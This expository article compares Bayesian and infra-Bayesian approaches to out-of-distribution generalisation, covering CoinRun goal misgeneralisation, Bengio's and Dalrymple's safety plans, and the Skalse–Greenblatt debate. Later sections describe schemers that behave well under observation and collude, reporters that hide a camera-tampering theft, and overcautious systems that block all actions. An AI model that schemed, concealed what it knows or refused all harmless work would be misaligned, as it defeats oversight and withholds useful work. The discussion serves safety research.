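# Infra-Bayesian Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation

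## What goes wrong in new situations, and what keeping several hypotheses means

In Bayesian methods for out-of-distribution generalisation, a learning system keeps several candidate explanations of its training data and assigns each a probability. Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020, extends the idea to learners that have no grounds for exact probabilities, or whose explanations are all incomplete. AI safety researchers study both because a trained system can behave well in every situation its developers tried and then behave wrongly in a new one. Advocates hold that a system with several explanations would make fewer such errors, or would at least detect when one is likely. Critics reply that this adds little to ordinary training and the common practice of training a few networks separately and comparing them.

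### Distribution shift and misgeneralisation

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Inputs from the new situations are called out-of-distribution. The shift can be mundane. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He also cites a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Plaut puts distribution shift at the centre of AI safety because developers presumably would not release a system that misbehaved in training, so misbehaviour in use probably comes from something that changed. He allows exceptions, such as rare faults that were always there but went unnoticed.

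Misgeneralisation is narrower. A system misgeneralises when it behaves correctly on the training data but wrongly in a new situation because it learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. Plaut's example is a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the counter. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three.

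*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, states that infinitely many functions match any training set but differ on other inputs, and that a system's inductive biases (the preferences that come from its architecture, optimiser, curriculum and so on) determine which one it learns. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call tasks with this problem underspecified. For example, if the birds in a set of photographs always appear in nature and the cars always in cities, a network can label every picture correctly from the background alone, but it will then mislabel a bird in a street. They also used images made of four tiles, any one of which was enough to give the right label. A network with standard training relied on a few pixels of one tile, a handwritten digit. It scored about 99% when only that tile carried the label and about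 50%, which is chance, when only one of the others did. Held-out images of the original kind would not have revealed this, because all four tiles agree in them.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration of misgeneralisation uses a video game called CoinRun. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward for success. It controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward.

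Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. Such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training, according to Plaut. In the altered levels, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where an agent in an unfamiliar situation does nothing sensible. They consider it more dangerous, because an agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

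In the training levels, the coin always sat beside an end wall, so the agent could have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which indicates that it had learned "go right". In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment and added a baseline, a script that only moves right and sometimes jumps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels and the script in 55.50%, so the agent got nearly all of its coins by accident.

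The agent could have learned the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere. A little variety was not enough in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before their agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

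Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The true goal is the intended one, and the proxy is the accidental one. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so such a level never gives a training signal against the proxy. Suppose the remaining, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and training stops at any policy whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy that meets this stopping condition will pursue the proxy at the expense of the true goal in use. For example, if distinguishing levels make up 1% of training and the tolerance is 2%, the training objective does not rule out such a policy.

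Their remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short. This requires developers to be able to generate distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. If every level available before release is non-distinguishing, they accept that another assumption is needed. Keeping several hypotheses looks most attractive in this case.

Brown and Young (2026) later studied how systematic these errors are in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairings of objects. Nothing in training constrained the agents' choices between these objects, but the choices were coherent. Giving each object a single score predicted which of two an agent would reach first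 more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally counted for more than colour, and values from the first stage persisted after the second. These are toy mazes, but the result suggests that a network trained on ambiguous data tends to extrapolate in one definite direction that nobody chose.

### Two hypotheses about one game

A Bayesian learner instead handles the ambiguity by assigning weights to a list of hypotheses, each a candidate account of how the data or the environment works. The initial weights are the prior. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the observation's probability under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior.

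Take two hypotheses about what earns the reward in CoinRun: "reach the coin", with prior 0.3, and "go right", with prior 0.7. The numbers are invented, though the larger weight on "go right" mimics the bias of the real networks. In every training level the coin sits at the right-hand end, so both hypotheses predict the reward perfectly, with probability 1. The posterior for "reach the coin" is then

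(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3,

which is where it started. A hundred thousand more levels of the same kind would leave it there. One level that paid out at a coin in the middle would give "go right" a probability of 0 and settle the matter.

Now suppose a new level in which the character starts in the middle, the coin lies to the left, and there is only time to reach one end. Reaching the target that earns the reward is worth 1, and reaching the other is worth 0. The agent may also ask a person which target earns the reward, which reduces its payoff by *c*, and then go there.

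| Action | If "reach the coin" is true (weight 0.3) | If "go right" is true (weight 0.7) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Ask, then go | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

The simplest use of the posterior is a Bayesian model average, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses by their weights. Without the option of asking, the average favours going right by 0.7 to 0.3, and the agent misses the coin as the ordinary network did. If the prior for "reach the coin" had been 0.6, the same procedure would have gone left. The data don't favour either hypothesis here, so the quality of the averaged prediction depends entirely on the prior.

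Averaging has done better in the game itself. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Aligned AI, had an agent explore 50 altered CoinRun levels without any reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, matching "go right" and "get the coin". An agent that maximised the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. The researchers describe this agent as trying to achieve both goals, which is impossible in the invented level above. When a person picked the correct candidate from two pictures, adding a single bit of information, the figure rose to 71.70%. These results are weak evidence because the algorithm is proprietary and outsiders cannot easily check them.

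Comparing the hypotheses can reveal disagreement that their average hides. Both recommend going right in the training levels, but they recommend opposite directions in the new level. If a learner draws two hypotheses independently according to their weights, the chance that their recommendations differ is 0 in training and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 in the new level. The learner can treat this increase as a warning whichever hypothesis is true, provided the minority hypothesis has enough weight. With a prior of 0.01 on "reach the coin", the chance of disagreement is only about 0.02, too low to trigger an alarm set at 0.05.

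A cautious rule also uses the hypotheses' weights to decide whether to ask for help. Going right is wrong with probability 0.3, so if an error carries a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3 and asking is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 0.3. If *c* is 0.4, the agent goes right without asking, even though its hypotheses disagree. If an error carries a loss of 10, the expected loss is 3 and the agent should ask whenever *c* is below 3. These calculations assume that the helper answers correctly and in time. The size of the loss therefore matters as much as the probability, and CoinRun is a mild test because the loss is small. Plaut points out that running to the wrong end does no harm beyond the missed coin, whereas the worrying systems are those whose wrong goal is actively harmful.

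### Ensembles, and hypotheses that are missing

A neural network has too many possible settings for anyone to list and weigh each one as a hypothesis, so practitioners often train several networks separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and average or compare their outputs. For example, one could train five CoinRun agents from different random initial settings and check whether they all move the same way.

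Networks trained from different starting points might well all learn the same wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralisation across multiple random seeds, and Teney and colleagues note that different starting points do not always produce significantly different models. If five networks all run right when the coin is on the left, they agree on the wrong answer, so comparing them gives no warning. An explicit Bayesian learner has the same trouble if its hypotheses are badly chosen. If its only hypotheses are "go right" and "go to the wall", they agree in that level, and the correct hypothesis, "go to the coin", is missing.

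Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. When this assumption fails, the problem is non-realizable, and more data can make the learner more confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that monsters appear in 20% of levels or in 60%, and gives them equal weight at first. The real figure is 45%. After 100 levels with 45 monsters, the posterior odds are about 82,000 to 1 in favour of 60%, so the learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give this tendency to become confidently wrong as a main reason for looking beyond Bayesian methods. They consider realizability implausible for any agent in the open world, because that world contains the agent itself and other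 systems at least as complex.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and then at least one player's assumption is false. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is still an open problem.

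One response is to replace exact weights with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one belief. For example, the set could contain every distribution that gives "reach the coin" a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. Infra-Bayesian theory generalises credal sets, adds its own rule for updating them, and judges a policy by its lowest expected value across the set.

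### Prediction, warning and caution

Advocates claim that keeping several hypotheses improves prediction, gives useful warnings and makes caution worthwhile. The CoinRun example shows that these are separate claims, because one can hold when another fails. Prediction improves if a learner with many hypotheses acts correctly in more new situations than a single network does. Experimenters can test this by measuring accuracy or reward after a shift, and in the two-hypothesis level the average fails. Warnings are useful if disagreement is high where the system is about to go wrong and low elsewhere, even if the system makes just as many errors. Caution is worthwhile only if the losses it avoids outweigh the effort of providing help, the delays and the tasks left undone.

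Plaut likewise treats detecting an unfamiliar situation and deciding how to act in it as separate research questions. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), for example, Tu Trinh and colleagues describe a CoinRun agent that benefited from asking a mentor for help but tended to ask only after making its mistake. Higher accuracy in an experiment does not show that the system would have recognised an unfamiliar situation, nor does a theorem about an agent that always asks in time show that it would guess well without help.

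## The argument between Skalse and Greenblatt, and the plans it concerned

In 2024, Joar Skalse and Ryan Greenblatt argued on the forum LessWrong about whether Bayesian methods offer AI safety anything that ordinary training and ensembles do not. Skalse thought they might make misgeneralisation rarer, or at least reveal it. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted both. They were commenting on a post of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which describes a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Most of the argument was about separate, detailed plans by Yoshua Bengio and David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the paper.

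### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio worries most about an AI that is confidently wrong about whether an action would cause harm. He thinks ordinary training makes such errors more likely because it tends to settle on one explanation of the data, and the training objective doesn't reward tracking the others. More data of the same kind may not help. If two quantities always rise and fall together, either could be causing the other, and observation alone may never show which. But the two explanations imply different results when someone deliberately changes one of the quantities, and an AI that acts in the world will make changes like that.

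Bengio's system would spread its belief over a very large set of hypotheses, written as computer programs. The prior favours short programs. A hypothesis whose description takes L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The system then updates on its data D in the usual way:

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H).

The meaning of harm is itself uncertain. Bengio would have the system infer its plausible meanings from the whole record of human culture, perhaps after a democratic process has stated in plain language which kind of harm matters. He would not ask people to label examples of harm, because a system could easily overfit to them by learning their accidental features.

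Before carrying out an action a in a context c, the system looks for a hypothesis H for which

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

The left side is the weight of H multiplied by the probability of harm if H is true. With a threshold of 0.01, a hypothesis that has weight 0.02 and gives the action a 90% chance of causing harm scores 0.018, so the system rejects the action even if every other hypothesis predicts no harm. The reasoning is that the true hypothesis should be among the plausible ones, so if none of those predicts harm, the true one doesn't either. Bengio and collaborators later proved bounds on the remaining risk in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

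Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly. Bengio proposes to train a large neural network to estimate the probabilities, since more computing power can improve the estimate without any new data. The most dangerous mistake would be to overlook a hypothesis that deserves a high weight, whereas giving weight to a false one would only make the network too cautious. Sampling from the network won't expose an overlooked hypothesis, because the network almost never generates the hypotheses it has wrongly ruled out. Bengio would therefore also sample from a more exploratory model, and would try to ensure that the network covers every theory humans have already written down, so that it could miss only theories that humans have missed too.

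Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to pursue the plan, which is a research project with basic questions still open. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists several. Researchers have not yet decided what language to write the prior in, or how to keep hypotheses consistent internally and with one another. A leading candidate for the approximation is the GFlowNet, a network that learns to generate each hypothesis with probability proportional to a reward, instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. Nobody knows how to check efficiently how close a trained GFlowNet comes to the distribution it should match, which is a serious gap because the plan's safety depends on not missing hypotheses.

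The design has also changed. Introducing an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Robert Wiblin writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that it only makes predictions, whereas people want agents. Bengio now believes he can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Wiblin reports that critics question how solid the approach would be in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

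### Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI

The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose need three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that controls the heating in a large building, the world model relates the AI's commands to the temperature of each boiler, and the specification might require that the chance of a boiler overheating on any day stay below one in a million. The verifier has to prove that the controller meets this requirement. Some influences, such as how many windows people open, may have no well-founded probability. An infra-Bayesian world model can include every distribution that the modellers cannot rule out, and the proof then has to hold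 for all of them. Such a model can still support a guarantee, provided that the set contains the true distribution.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model, which will contain errors. Skalse suggests monitoring the AI during use for signs that the model is inaccurate, and switching to a safe mode when they appear. Bengio sees a close link between his plan and Dalrymple's. He writes that the best way to run his search for a harmful hypothesis would be to prove that none exists, which is the approach Dalrymple proposes to explore.

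The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up Dalrymple's plan as a programme called Safeguarded AI. AISI notes that some of this approach's methods currently rely on fully formal descriptions, and that better ways of moving between natural and formal language could widen their use. The open problems it lists include tools for translating informal claims step by step, and world models whose probability estimates agree at different levels of detail. Much of the forum argument was about the size of the gap between specifying a boiler, which existing engineering can do, and specifying what an AI system may do to a society.

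### One hypothesis or many

Greenblatt welcomed work on any interpretable hypothesis that predicts well on a hard task, such as guessing the next word of a text, but thought the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan added little. He cautioned that he was not an expert on either plan and might have important details wrong. Skalse answered that Bayesian methods have a core advantage in handling out-of-distribution situations, which he considered arguably as important as interpretability. He suggested that most AI safety problems are cases of misgeneralisation. Ordinary machine learning has no straightforward remedy for this because it maintains a single hypothesis at a time.

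Greenblatt put the share of such problems at about half and pointed out that one can stretch the description to cover almost anything. If someone trains a system on fifth-grade mathematics and then uses it on the Riemann hypothesis, its failure is technically a failure to generalise. Skalse agreed and said he did not want to rely much on the word "most".

Greenblatt also doubted that a network keeps only one hypothesis, since it may already be an implicit ensemble of a vast number of models. Skalse granted that this is probably true to some extent, but he listed several failures as evidence that it isn't enough. They included the CoinRun agent that learned to move to the right and a network that learned to detect smiles when its developers wanted it to detect criminality. In each case, several patterns fitted the training data, and the network gave one of them far too much weight. Skalse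 allowed that enough varied data might mostly solve the problem, but thought it hard to be confident of that.

These failures support only part of Skalse's case. They are good evidence that whatever variety a network contains does not reliably make it uncertain when it should be. But nobody in these examples gave a Bayesian learner the same data, so the failures are not evidence that one would have done better. An experiment could test that claim directly by giving both learners the same data and measuring their confidence on inputs where the patterns conflict.

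### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian learner isn't guaranteed to have reliable uncertainty in new situations either, and Greenblatt argued that its reliability depends entirely on its prior. If the prior is the one implicit in ordinary networks, it favours the rules those networks tend to learn. The posterior will then contain many networks with the same spurious correlation, and its uncertainty will be much like an ensemble's. He also asked whether an ensemble of five networks helps and, if not, why five samples from a Bayesian posterior would.

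Suppose that the intended rule has posterior weight w and that training one network amounts to drawing one hypothesis from the posterior. The chance that n networks all miss the intended rule is then (1 − w)^n. With five networks, this is about 17% if w is 0.3 and about 95% if w is 0.01. If w is 0.01, it would take about 300 networks to have a 95% chance of including the intended rule. An exact Bayesian learner would always give the rule its weight of 0.01, but this difference from a small ensemble only matters if the learner acts on weights that small.

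Perhaps the Bayesian learner has a better prior than an ordinary network does. Greenblatt then asked why developers could not build the same preference into ordinary training through regularisation, which adds a penalty for unwanted kinds of solution to the training objective. The mathematics partly supports him. For a list of hypotheses, training with a penalty of −log P(H) means minimising

−log P(D | H) − log P(H),

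and the hypothesis that minimises this sum is the one with the highest posterior weight. In CoinRun, where "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit the data perfectly, such a learner would choose "go right" with a prior of 0.7 on it, and would switch to the coin if the prior for the coin rose above a half.

But the regularised learner still keeps only the hypothesis with the most weight. It behaves the same whether that hypothesis has 51% of the weight or 99%, and it keeps no alternatives whose disagreement could serve as a warning. Skalse replied similarly that the problem in his examples was less the prior than the need to keep track of all plausible alternatives, which networks do not do robustly. He conceded that ensembles might help, but said they do not seem to work that well in practice.

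This part of the dispute is empirical, and experiments with small ensembles can check Skalse's remark about ensembles. For small networks, researchers can also sample from something close to the exact posterior and compare the samples with an ensemble that has the same architecture and uses the same amount of compute. If the posterior samples repeat the ensemble's mistakes, Greenblatt is right about network-like priors. Adding an ensemble of regularised networks to the comparison would show how much of any improvement came from the prior and how much from the inference.

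### Caution over a million models

A small ensemble may miss the hypothesis that matters, but adding more hypotheses may bring in some that predict disaster from almost any action. Greenblatt asked how a system that is conservative over a million models would ever do anything.

Skalse answered with what he called partial hypotheses. A building picked at random from anywhere on earth almost certainly has a door and a roof, even though any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million. Similarly, one can be fairly confident that the stock market will grow on average, though it would be foolish to bet on one exact path. Skalse thought that such hypotheses are enough in many cases, and possibly in all.

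The door is nearly certain because almost every floor plan has one and the plans' tiny probabilities add up. Probabilities of harm add up in the same way. If 1,000 out of a million equally likely models predict that an action causes harm and the rest predict none, the probability of harm is 0.001, and whether to go ahead depends on how bad the harm would be. A system that rejected any action that even one model predicted to be harmful would reject this one however minor the harm.

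Applied literally, Bengio's test would instead be too permissive. Each of the million models has a weight of only 0.000001, so with a threshold of 0.01 none of them could trigger a rejection, even if all million predicted harm. To work, the test would have to group similar models or estimate the total probability of harm by sampling, which Bengio also suggests. Skalse's reply therefore works for a system that adds up probabilities, but not for one that stops whenever any single model predicts harm.

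Dalrymple, posting as davidad, calls an AI that does nothing the most likely failure mode of his own plan. He also thinks people can specify some ambitious tasks without causing this, such as having robots install solar panels without injuring animals or irreversibly altering existing structures, and talk to people only from a highly structured script. Where the outcomes are known, it is easy to measure whether a system is too cautious. One would run it on a set of proposed actions and count the harmless ones it blocks and the harmful ones it lets through, at several thresholds, then do the same with an ordinary ensemble.

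### Skalse's concession, and four possible advantages

Skalse later wrote that he was less optimistic than Greenblatt thought. He was not claiming that Bayesian methods can solve out-of-distribution generalisation in practice, or that other methods cannot. He had wanted to explain why the Bayesian part is central to the motivation for Bengio's plan. He had been very sceptical of Bayesian methods himself until he talked to Bengio. He also agreed that a Bayesian learner with a network-like prior should, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble.

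Skalse still saw four ways in which an explicitly Bayesian method might be better. It might approximate the posterior well with far fewer resources than a huge ensemble needs, and it might be easier to prove guarantees about. It might also make it easier to condition on events with very low posterior probability, such as someone carrying out a particular complex plan. Finally, its prior might be easier to interpret or reprogram. He called all this speculation until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse.

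Greenblatt was interested only in the interpretable prior, and he did not see why it required Bayes. He thought an ensemble of interpretable predictors that could model the world as well as the smartest AI would be very useful, but the achievement would be making the predictors interpretable. He also complained that the case for Bengio's plan was missing a step. It explained how one might sample from a posterior, but he had seen no proposal for improving generalisation that depended on such sampling.

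Greenblatt seems too quick to dismiss conditioning on rare events, because Bengio's search for dangerous hypotheses depends on it. Bengio's system would sample from P(H | harm, a, c, D), the distribution of hypotheses given that the action causes harm. If hypotheses that predict harm make up a ten-thousandth of the posterior, an ensemble needs about 30,000 networks for a 95% chance of including one, whereas a good conditional sampler could produce one directly. This might be the missing step. But the sampler loses this advantage if it never learned about the rare hypotheses, which Bengio identifies as the serious danger. An experiment could plant an improbable hypothesis that predicts harm in a problem small enough to solve exactly, then compare how much computing each method uses to find it.

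### Knowing what a hypothesis predicts about harm

Greenblatt had another reason to think the argument over Bayes was beside the point. He was not especially worried about models that fail to understand a situation, and he expected errors from spurious correlations to go away once models are smart enough to automate research and development. He was more concerned about models that in some sense know what is going on but do not report it. Getting a model to report what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

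The standard illustration, from the Alignment Research Center, is a diamond in a vault with a camera pointing at it. One model predicts what the camera will show. Developers train a component called the reporter to answer whether the diamond is still there, using cases they can judge themselves. In those cases, the rule "say whether the diamond is there" gives the same answers as "say what a person watching the footage would believe". The two rules give different answers if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. This ambiguity has the same form as the one in CoinRun, but here the predictor may represent the theft accurately while the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

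Greenblatt objected to a Bayesian solution because rules that imitate human judgement take up too much of the prior. Developers could sample several reporters and reject an action when the reporters disagree, but he expected this to be of limited help, and he expected a posterior to help no more than an ensemble. Lowering the threshold for rejecting an action could catch an honest reporter with a small weight. But a reporter that flags an action whenever a person would be puzzled also fits the training cases, and listening to it would block most actions that people don't already understand.

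Greenblatt described the remaining work as two steps. Developers need access to the relevant latent variables, meaning facts such as the diamond's location that lie behind the observations, and the hypothesis that supplies them must predict these about as well as the AI it is checking. They also need a definition of harm in terms of those variables. He thought that people could write the definition by hand in most cases, and that all the interesting work was in getting access to the variables, which is simply ELK. At least one sympathetic writer agrees, granting in a forum post on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that obtaining the Bayesian oracle, including solving ELK for the estimates of harm, is the hard part, and adding that Bengio would probably say the same.

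Skalse thought whether developers would have to solve ELK or interpretability depends on how they build the world model. If they train an opaque network to predict raw sensory data and then try to extract the important variables, they would probably have to solve one of the two, and he was not optimistic about that. They could instead train a network to predict the important variables directly, or have people and language models write the world model by hand.

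Direct prediction needs training cases in which someone knows the true values, and then it has to generalise beyond them. Skalse accepted this restriction and had in mind a world model that developers train on known values and use only in situations that are, in some sense, within the range of its training data. This is a significant concession, since he had begun by recommending Bayesian methods for unfamiliar situations.

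Skalse argued that the restricted version would still be useful because a situation can be unfamiliar to the AI that acts without being unfamiliar to the world model. In chess, for example, learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat a chess AI within some number of moves. They could have people search for winning strategies and train the AI against any they find, but this gives little assurance against strategies that nobody tried. Or they could train a network on the rules as a world model, estimate statistically how often it is wrong, and verify the chess AI against it. Skalse considered this a much stronger guarantee, though he acknowledged that the chess AI might exploit the world model's remaining errors.

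The disagreement about ELK can be tested where experimenters know the truth and hide it from the training process. Redwood Research has made benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering, which appear among Greenblatt's listed posts. On such a test, Bengio's approach would have to identify more tampered cases than an ensemble of reporters does, without rejecting many more honest ones.

Scheming, in which an AI behaves well under observation so that it can pursue other aims later, is a harder version of the same problem. Greenblatt argued that if every model in an ensemble is a schemer, the models may cooperate with one another, and he saw no reason why a Bayesian posterior would contain honest models when an ensemble did not. Skalse did not dispute this. He replied that the world model is not supposed to be an agent, and that developers are unlikely to get a schemer unless they train a model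 on agentic tasks or train it to model something that might itself scheme, such as a human. He agreed that a guarantee would need some further property, such as interpretability. These exceptions apply broadly to Bengio's plan, because its system learns from the whole of human culture, and even more so to his more recent proposal to turn the predictor into an agent.

### Whether the world model can predict well enough

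Greenblatt had a separate objection to Dalrymple's plan. He took it to require people to build, by hand, an interpretable infra-Bayesian world model that predicts as well as the AI it checks. He thought this was very likely to be totally unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. He also thought infra-Bayesian caution would not solve the problem, because caution only helps once the world model predicts well. His example was an AI that writes code that might contain a zero-day, an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not know about. If the world model cannot distinguish zero-days from safe code, nobody will ever be able to run any of the code.

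As an illustration with invented numbers, let running a safe program be worth 1, running a zero-day −100, and running nothing 0. Suppose the world model can only narrow the probability of a zero-day to between 0 and 0.5, whatever the program. The lowest expected value of running it is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, so a cautious system refuses every program. If a better model can narrow the range for a particular safe program to between 0 and 0.001, the same rule gives a lowest expected value of 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, and the system runs it.

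Greenblatt also doubted the proof step, though less firmly. If a world model is so detailed that running it on many inputs is impractical, proving anything about its predictions will be even harder.

Skalse thought this described the plan inaccurately, because people need not build the world model by hand, and the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, within the range of outputs the AI may produce. Greenblatt was not convinced that this makes the task easier, because almost anything can influence those variables. He compared it to building a text predictor that only has to handle scientific papers in lower case, which he thought would be just as hard as building a general one.

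Skalse pointed out that engineers can already prove a cryptographic protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it, or prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the whole climate. A proof that an AI will never copy itself to an external computer might likewise need only a modest world model. Greenblatt accepted that such checks improve safety, but he wanted an interesting case that conventional tools cannot verify and a specially built world model can. He doubted that a perfectly interpretable model with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would provide one.

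Skalse agreed that such a model would not be much use for proving safety properties, because GPT-3's abilities were wide but shallow and most proofs need narrow but deep knowledge. He suggested a detailed computational model of the human body, which could be used to prove whether a given chemical is safe to swallow. The model could then constrain an AI that develops drugs, even one that knows many things the model leaves out. No such model existed, but he thought AI tools might help create one before too long.

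Skalse's argument that a world model need not cover everything is more convincing than Greenblatt's objection, since the models in his engineering examples plainly do not. But those examples come from fields where people had already worked out which details they could ignore, and Greenblatt's zero-day case is difficult because nobody knows that in advance. A successful drug-safety model of the kind Skalse describes would be strong evidence for Dalrymple's plan, particularly if it approved most of the harmless compounds developers submitted.

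## Theorems about Bayesian learners that act cautiously

Skalse thought it might be easier to prove guarantees about explicitly Bayesian methods than about ensembles. Several such proofs exist for Bayesian methods. They assume realizability, in the sense that the prior gives the true hypothesis positive weight. This weight, which theorists call a grain of truth, can be tiny.

### Predictions along the learner's own path

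In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the predictions of any learner with a grain of truth eventually become about as good as if it knew the true environment. The forum post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesian theory, stresses that this holds on policy, meaning for the events the learner meets while it keeps following the same policy.

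Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight 0.001. The Bayesian model average then gives every sequence of observations, however long, at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, because the true hypothesis contributes that much on its own. If the learner gave each of ten observations half its true probability, those errors alone would exceed this factor of 1,000, since 2^10 is 1,024. On average, its predictions for other observations cannot make up for the shortfall, so large errors must eventually stop.

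The theorem gives no time bound, though. A false hypothesis might match the truth for a million steps and then differ at the one step where an error is disastrous.

Beliefs about actions the learner never tries can also stay wrong forever. Suppose it knows that a left button gives an average reward of 0.5. It assigns weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that the right button gives 0.2 and weight 0.1 to the true hypothesis that it gives 0.9. The right button's expected reward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, so a learner that maximises expected reward always presses left. It predicts the results perfectly but never corrects its belief about the right button. If it had instead overestimated the right button's reward, it would have pressed the button and discovered the error, but this is a bad way to learn about an action that causes irreversible harm.

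### Bounding harm with independent data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues study a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. The learner has a finite or countably infinite list of theories, which includes the true theory with a positive prior. Each theory gives probabilities for the observations and for whether an action would cause harm. The guardrail rejects an action if its upper estimate of the probability that the action causes harm is above a threshold. Developers don't have to define harm explicitly, but they need data that are informative about it, and the paper leaves how to produce such data to future work.

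As in Bengio's earlier plan, the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic plausible theory, because the correct theory may be in the minority. When some theories fit the data better than others, the guardrail needs a rule for deciding which count as plausible.

The simpler theorem covers independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution. Write w(τ) for the posterior weight of a theory τ and h(τ) for the probability of harm it gives to the action. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ with the largest product w(τ′) × h(τ′) and uses h(τ′) as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory τ* ends up with the largest weight, and then

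w(τ*) × h(τ′) ≥ w(τ′) × h(τ′) ≥ w(τ*) × h(τ*).

The left inequality holds because τ* has the most weight, and the right one because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*), so the estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. But on average, each observation increases the logarithm of the odds favouring the truth over a single rival by the relative entropy, a measure of how different their predictions are. If a coin is fair and the rival theory is that it has a 60% chance of landing heads, the relative entropy is about 0.02 per flip, so going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 225 flips.

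A more serious restriction is that no two theories may give the same distribution over observations. This excludes the CoinRun problem, where "reach the coin" and "go right" predict the same results in every training level.

### Why the true theory rarely loses much weight

The theorem for dependent data drops this restriction and also allows the agent's choices to affect what it sees next. In this setting, the true theory may never come to dominate, but it is unlikely to lose much of its weight.

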